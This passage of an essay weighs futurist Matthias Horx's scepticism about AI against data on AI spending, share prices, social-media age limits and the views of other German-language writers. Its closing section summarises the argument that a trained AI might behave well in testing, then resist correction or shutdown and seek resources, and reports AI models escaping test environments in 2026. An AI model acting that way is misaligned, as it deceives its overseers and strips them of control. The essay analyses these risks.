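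A fairer test would compare industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that use it little. If output per hour had grown no faster in the heavy users by the early 2030s, Horx's scepticism would have held up. A clear and lasting lead that nothing else explained would count against him.

### The money behind the euphoria

Horx told Pfister that the euphoria about AI was "extremely economically driven". Spending has since grown. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about 97 billion dollars in 2020 and more than 400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed 800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the five companies earn from their operations. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans to pay for data centres. Companies with such commitments need customers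 who believe AI will save them money, so Horx is right that hype has a strong commercial motive.

The same sums are a sign that many of the sellers believe their own forecasts. A company that only wanted to exploit a fashion would be unlikely to spend more than it earns from its operations on buildings and chips that may take years to pay off. The sellers could still be wrong, as railway and telecommunications companies were when they overbuilt.

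The boom has raised American output less than its size suggests. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without it. He estimates that building data centres alone has raised gross domestic product by only about 0.3 per cent, because the companies import most of the equipment. The effect is about 0.6 per cent if the accompanying rise in share prices is included, since people spend more when their shares gain value. These figures measure extra spending and leave out any gain from using AI at work, so they cannot be used to test what Horx says about savings.

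AI share prices fell sharply in autumn 2026. Furman warned in November that if the stock market gains disappear, much of the extra growth could disappear too. Such a loss would hurt the economy, but it would not show that the technology fails.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect, and small changes in those expectations can move it a lot. In a common textbook formula, a share is worth D / (r − g), where D is next year's payment to shareholders, r the annual return they demand, and g the rate at which they expect the payment to grow. With a payment of 4 dollars, a return of 10 per cent and growth of 6 per cent, the share is worth 100 dollars. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5 per cent, its value falls by a fifth to 80 dollars, even though they still expect the business to grow every year.

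A company's share price can even fall because the technology works. If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes down the price of using them, and customers receive most of the benefit. The autumn losses suggest that investors had expected too much, which would be a case of hype. But they are weak evidence about whether an insurance company that bought an AI system now settles its claims with less work.

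The behaviour of companies that buy AI is a better guide. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality and that Klarna would recruit people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant. If many companies rehired staff as Klarna did and then also gave up the software, Horx's talk of a fallacy would look justified. He would be wrong if they kept paying for it for years and served the same customers equally well with fewer staff.

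## Warnings, promises and Horx's expectation that society will adapt

Horx expects AI to bring neither catastrophe nor abundance. On the Bundesregierung podcast in August 2023, he said most people will not want to do without the human element and will put up a kind of resistance if companies add AI to everything. "But that will regulate itself," he added. Other German-language writers expect far greater upheaval, and two of them started from the same low opinion of chatbots as he did.

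### Conformism and misuse

Schneider, an emeritus professor of German literature at Bochum, published his essay on AI conformism in the Zurich daily NZZ on 1 April 2023. He describes chatbots much as Horx does, as machines that rewrite existing human culture, good and bad, on command. But he calls ChatGPT a "Trojan bomb" that will devastate culture and scholarship and soon end journalism. He thinks journalists welcomed it so warmly because their own work had long been just as predictable.

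Schneider thinks it hardly matters what the machines will be able to do. Some experts take comfort in the machines' stupidity, but he replies that the atomic bomb is intellectually stupid too. The comparison is overblown, but it exposes a gap in Horx's reasoning. A machine that produces only clichés can still do damage if publishers prefer them because they cost nothing. The Zurich literature professor Philipp Theisohn is more worried about politics. He told Kedves (2025), in *Mit KI füttern wir eine kleine Kaste*, that AI feeds a small caste with little interest in democracy.

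Schneider's remedy is close to what Horx would call a counter-trend. Schneider writes that after mass enthusiasm had helped to bring about the First World War, artists and scientists rebelled against common-sense thinking, and that only a similar revolt could save us now. His examples include Dada, the Bauhaus, James Joyce and quantum mechanics. He also recalls that in Germany the rebellion ended in exile, war and concentration camps, so by his own account it did not prevent the next disaster.

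The psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer, who has worked on neural networks for more than thirty years, disagrees with Horx about what machines can do. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a book he finished in July 2023, he writes that machines now have ideas, and he calls the claim that only humans have intuition simply false. According to the subtitle, AI both rescues and threatens us, and the book's subjects range from cancer screening and new antibiotics to drone swarms and chemical weapons.

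The benefits and dangers of AI often come from the same ability. Drug research is Horx's standard example of AI that does good out of sight, but people can also misuse this kind of AI unnoticed. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set their drug-discovery program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and that within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that might be lethal.

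Spitzer admits that a chatting robot wiping out humanity sounds absurd at first. But he is unsettled by a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of researchers in language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war this century. They answered before ChatGPT appeared, so the excitement about it cannot explain their worry. Still, the figure is the share of researchers who considered such a catastrophe possible, not an estimate of its probability.

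### Abundance with a timetable

Sven Gábor Jánszky, who heads the think tank 2b AHEAD, calls digitalisation the greatest opportunity for humanity. He set out a timetable on the blog of the software company d.velop (*The Future of AI and Digitalisation*, 2025). He expects Germany to have almost full employment and five to six million unfilled jobs until 2035, because the baby boomers are retiring. After that, he expects there will no longer be enough paid work for everyone, and people might work four hours a day or two days a week. Around 2040, billions of AI systems could run the basic processes of the economy.

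Horx's complaint about the runaway narrative of technology prophets doesn't apply to these forecasts, because they have dates. Anyone can check in the late 2030s whether Germany has run short of paid work. Jánszky is less reliable on chemistry. He expects AI that designs molecules to lead to "new elements in the periodic table" by 2035. But new molecules are only new arrangements of known atoms, and a new element needs more protons in its nucleus than any known one. Physicists make such elements by smashing nuclei together.

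Jánszky says people will have the chance to become more human again because machines will do the work. Horx shares this hope and told Pfister that AI will lead us back to our humanity, but he expects this because people will learn how to handle the technology. The two differ most over how much choice people have. Jánszky says that neither he nor his audience can change the development, which large companies drive, and that they can only make the best of it. If he is right, the resistance Horx counts on will achieve little.

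Handelsblatt devoted 80 pages to AI on 30 June 2023. On the cover of *Aufbruch in eine neue Zeit* (2023), the newspaper asked whether AI makes people rich, or even immortal. In the table of contents, it qualified immortality as living for ever "at least virtually".

The editor-in-chief, Sebastian Matthes, made more cautious claims than those on his cover. He expected AI to change work, medicine and learning profoundly, but thought predicting exactly how was about as credible as predicting the effects of printing would have been in the fifteenth century. He also agreed with Horx that the model behind ChatGPT could create nothing new, "as things stand". Horx made the claim without that qualification nine months later, and Matthes's version has held up better.

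### Gerd Leonhard's change of mind

Gerd Leonhard, a German futurist who lives in Zurich, shares Horx's humanism and once shared his view of chatbots. In February 2023 he told Wilma Fasola (2023), in *Das Problem ist, dass wir immer einen Schritt zu spät sind*, that ChatGPT answers like a stochastic parrot and would not replace good writers. He said the biggest problem was that we would become like AI, not that AI would overtake us.

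By November 2025 Horx was much more alarmed. In *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät*, an interview with Felix Müller (2025) for a sponsored NZZ supplement, he said that nobody should build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans in nearly every intellectual task, because nobody could undo it. He imagined one with an IQ of 50,000, but that number is meaningless because IQ tests only rank people against each other.

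Leonhard would allow AI as a tool but put "god-like" AI under strict global rules, such as a legal limit on the performance of chips. The limit would also have to cover total computing power, because a company can connect many weaker chips. He thought there was still time for regulation, though by 2030 it might be too late.

Horx and Leonhard broadly want technology that serves people and leaves them in charge, but they disagree about how capable they expect AI to become. Society can take its time and correct mistakes as they appear if AI continues to repeat language without understanding it, but waiting is risky if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Leonhard gave Müller no technical reason for his date, so the interview doesn't settle who is right.

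Leonhard does not trust society to adapt in time either. He told Müller that it would probably take a major incident, such as a financial system failing for weeks. In *Gerd Leonhard's Keynote on AI and the Human Future* (Leonhard, 2026), his talk in Barcelona on 17 November, he repeated the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that we have Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and god-like technology.

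Gerd Leonhard's language has also moved closer to that of the AI companies. *digital ethics* (2026), on his website, describes AI as a digital enclave of millions of synthetic citizens, each more intelligent than any Nobel laureate. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used a very similar image, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", to describe a possible future, whereas Leonhard's site is describing the present.

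### Why doom and salvation sell the same product

People who sell AI and people who warn about it can use the same images because both need their audience to believe it is immensely powerful. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) traces how this worked for ChatGPT, drawing on the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent figures, mostly from the technology industry, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024.

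Bareis found that companies presented text predictors as sources of knowledge, inviting users to ask them anything. Newspapers dwelt on uncanny episodes, such as the Microsoft chatbot that urged a reporter to leave his wife, and portrayed competition between companies as a battle. The excitement peaked in 2023, when industry figures and researchers called for a six-month pause in development and then warned of human extinction. No company paused, but the warnings made the product seem momentous. According to Bareis, they also drew attention away from who controls the models and data.

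The Handelsblatt issue follows the same pattern. In one article, OpenAI head Sam Altman expects AI that can master any human intellectual task by about 2030 and warns that AI could become as dangerous as an atomic bomb. Budrich and Esser (2023) observed in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?* that the public debate swung between doomsday and enthusiasm, and that people credited computing power with human traits, above all a hunger for power.

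Bareis explains well why extreme predictions spread, but he does not show whether they are true. His definition of hype includes the word "implausible", so he would have to show separately that the warnings are implausible. Some of those who gave the warnings, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were not selling a chatbot. Bareis's study therefore supports Horx's suspicion of the spectacle without refuting the warnings.

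### Counter-trends and the matrix effect

Horx said on the podcast that he thought Germany would not look very different in 2028, perhaps a little calmer and greener. He did not believe society would tolerate the digitalisation of everything.

The book *15 Gegentrends*, which he wrote with Tristan Horx, Lena Papasabbas and Nina Pfuderer, names the forms this resistance might take. The counter-trends listed in Textilzeitung include "Deep Talking" in response to the triumph of language AI, "Slownovation" in response to constant digital innovation, and the "revenge of the analogue" in response to permanent connection. The list also includes a less comforting one, "neo-machos", in response to feminism.

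Horx insists that counter-trends complement trends rather than reject them. That is sensible, but it makes "Deep Talking" hard to test, because someone can let a chatbot write all her emails and still spend long evenings talking to friends. The idea would be harder to reconcile with people also having their intimate conversations with machines. In a 2025 survey by the American organisation Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real friends.

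People can also adapt in the wrong direction. Horx uses the term "matrix effect" for our habit of turning ourselves into machines or rebuilding our surroundings to suit machines that were supposed to serve us. On the podcast, he gave the example of self-driving cars. For them to travel safely at higher speeds, he said, a country would have to rebuild its whole motorway network so that the cars could read it, and could no longer have roadworks with shifted lane markings.

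The example has not held up well. In November 2025 Waymo extended its driverless service to ordinary motorways around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. It had fitted the cars with better sensors and detailed maps, and nobody had to rebuild the roads.

Language offers better evidence for the effect. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin analysed recordings of hundreds of thousands of talks and podcasts. They found that after ChatGPT appeared, speakers used words typical of its output, such as "delve", noticeably more often. The change is small, but it is the kind Horx means, and it did not require speakers or listeners to agree to it.

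### Fear and the third media crisis

Horx used to be harder on people who worry. In Kompass' *Zukunft braucht Mut* (2016), he said that fears about the future have little to do with reality and that fear is a bad adviser. The fourth rule in his 2019 book *15½ Regeln für die Zukunft* is to trust natural intelligence instead of fearing artificial intelligence.

On the Bundesregierung podcast, by contrast, Horx defended "German Angst" when the host mentioned it. Fear can paralyse people, he said, but it can also be an instinct that something is not quite right. He counted himself among those who had promoted digitalisation without looking closely at how it affected the way people communicate. He said the internet had turned out to do great cultural harm, such as hatred and constant agitation, and he wanted politicians to step in earlier.

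In the December 2024 interview *Wir schießen gerne mit den alten Kanonen auf neue Phänomene*, Horx said that the internet and AI are changing communication "in a dangerous way". He sees this as humanity's third media crisis, after those set off by the invention of writing and the printing press. Printing had gruesome side effects, he said. It fuelled religious fanaticism, and one of its early successes was the *Hexenhammer*, a manual for persecuting witches. He still trusts that every one-sided development produces an opposing impulse.

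The comparison with printing undermines that trust. The *Hexenhammer* appeared in the 1480s, the worst witch hunts came about a century later, and European courts were still executing people for witchcraft in the eighteenth century. Historians estimate that there were roughly 40,000 to 60,000 victims. Society did eventually adapt to the printing press, but the expectation that "it will regulate itself" offers little reassurance if the process can take three hundred years.

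### What people have accepted and what they have refused

Chatbots have spread much faster than resistance to them. In surveys for the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, 23 per cent of people in Germany had tried ChatGPT by spring 2023, and 65 per cent were using such systems by autumn 2025. Yet more than four in five respondents in the 2023 survey wanted legal rules for AI. Many people evidently use the technology while distrusting it. This fits Horx's idea of a counter-trend that complements the trend, but not the idea that resistance will keep AI out of large parts of life.

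Age limits are his best evidence. In December 2024 he saw a massive trend in Scandinavia towards banning smartphones for under-15s and predicted that it would prevail. A month later he told Pfister that Ireland was introducing a minimum age for smartphones. He was right about the general direction, but Ireland had no legal minimum age, only voluntary agreements among parents, and the new laws elsewhere cover social media accounts, not phones. The Danish government agreed on a limit of 15 in November 2025, and Australia has barred under-16s from the large platforms since December 2025.

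Most German adults agree with him here. In a 2025 survey by the ifo Institute in Munich, 85 per cent of them supported a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. So did 47 per cent of the teenagers, which confirms Horx's remark that even many young people want limits.

He also told Pfister that people were starting to leave social media and that user numbers were already falling. The number of users worldwide was still rising, but an analysis the Financial Times published in October 2025 found that the time people spent on these platforms had peaked in 2022 and dropped by almost a tenth by the end of 2024.

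These limits took a long time, and parliaments had to impose them. Facebook opened to everyone over 13 in 2006, and a generation grew up in the 19 years before the Australian ban took effect.

AI itself became a political issue more quickly. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties in the American midterm elections of November 2026 campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In Europe, pressure from business has also worked against regulation. More than a hundred executives asked the European Union to change its planned AI law in June 2023, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. So Horx was right to expect resistance, but other interests can outweigh it.

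### Superintelligence

Horx did not mention superintelligence on the podcast in August 2023 or in his interviews with Textilzeitung, Karg and Pfister. He may have discussed it in his regular column, but he did not answer the technical arguments about AI that escapes human control in any of these four conversations. Germans have made these arguments too, including the novelist Karl von Wendt, who writes as Karl Olsberg. He discussed with Reinhard Heil how such a system could threaten humanity's existence or severely limit its future.

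The usual argument does not assume that the machine is conscious. Developers train a system to succeed at tasks, but they cannot reliably tell which goals it has learned. Whatever its goals, it is more likely to achieve them if nobody switches it off and it controls more money and computers. A capable system might therefore behave well during testing and resist correction later. Critics reply that trained models may never pursue goals so consistently.

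The computer scientist Stuart Russell once held a view much like Horx's. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that in the 1990s he had assumed dangerous AI was very far away and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks as they became visible. He began to doubt this during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, so his change of mind carries some weight, though it doesn't prove Horx wrong.

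Gradual adjustment works when people can see the harm, survive it and still change course. Parents could see what smartphones did to their children, and voters could ask for a law. In 2026, AI models from several companies entered real systems outside the test environment during tests. Customers could not have prevented this by refusing to buy a chatbot or by preferring deep conversation. Developers have to contain such systems before testing them, and governments have to check that they do. Horx's gradualism could still prove right if early failures stay small and developers learn from them, but only because engineers and regulators acted without waiting for public resistance.
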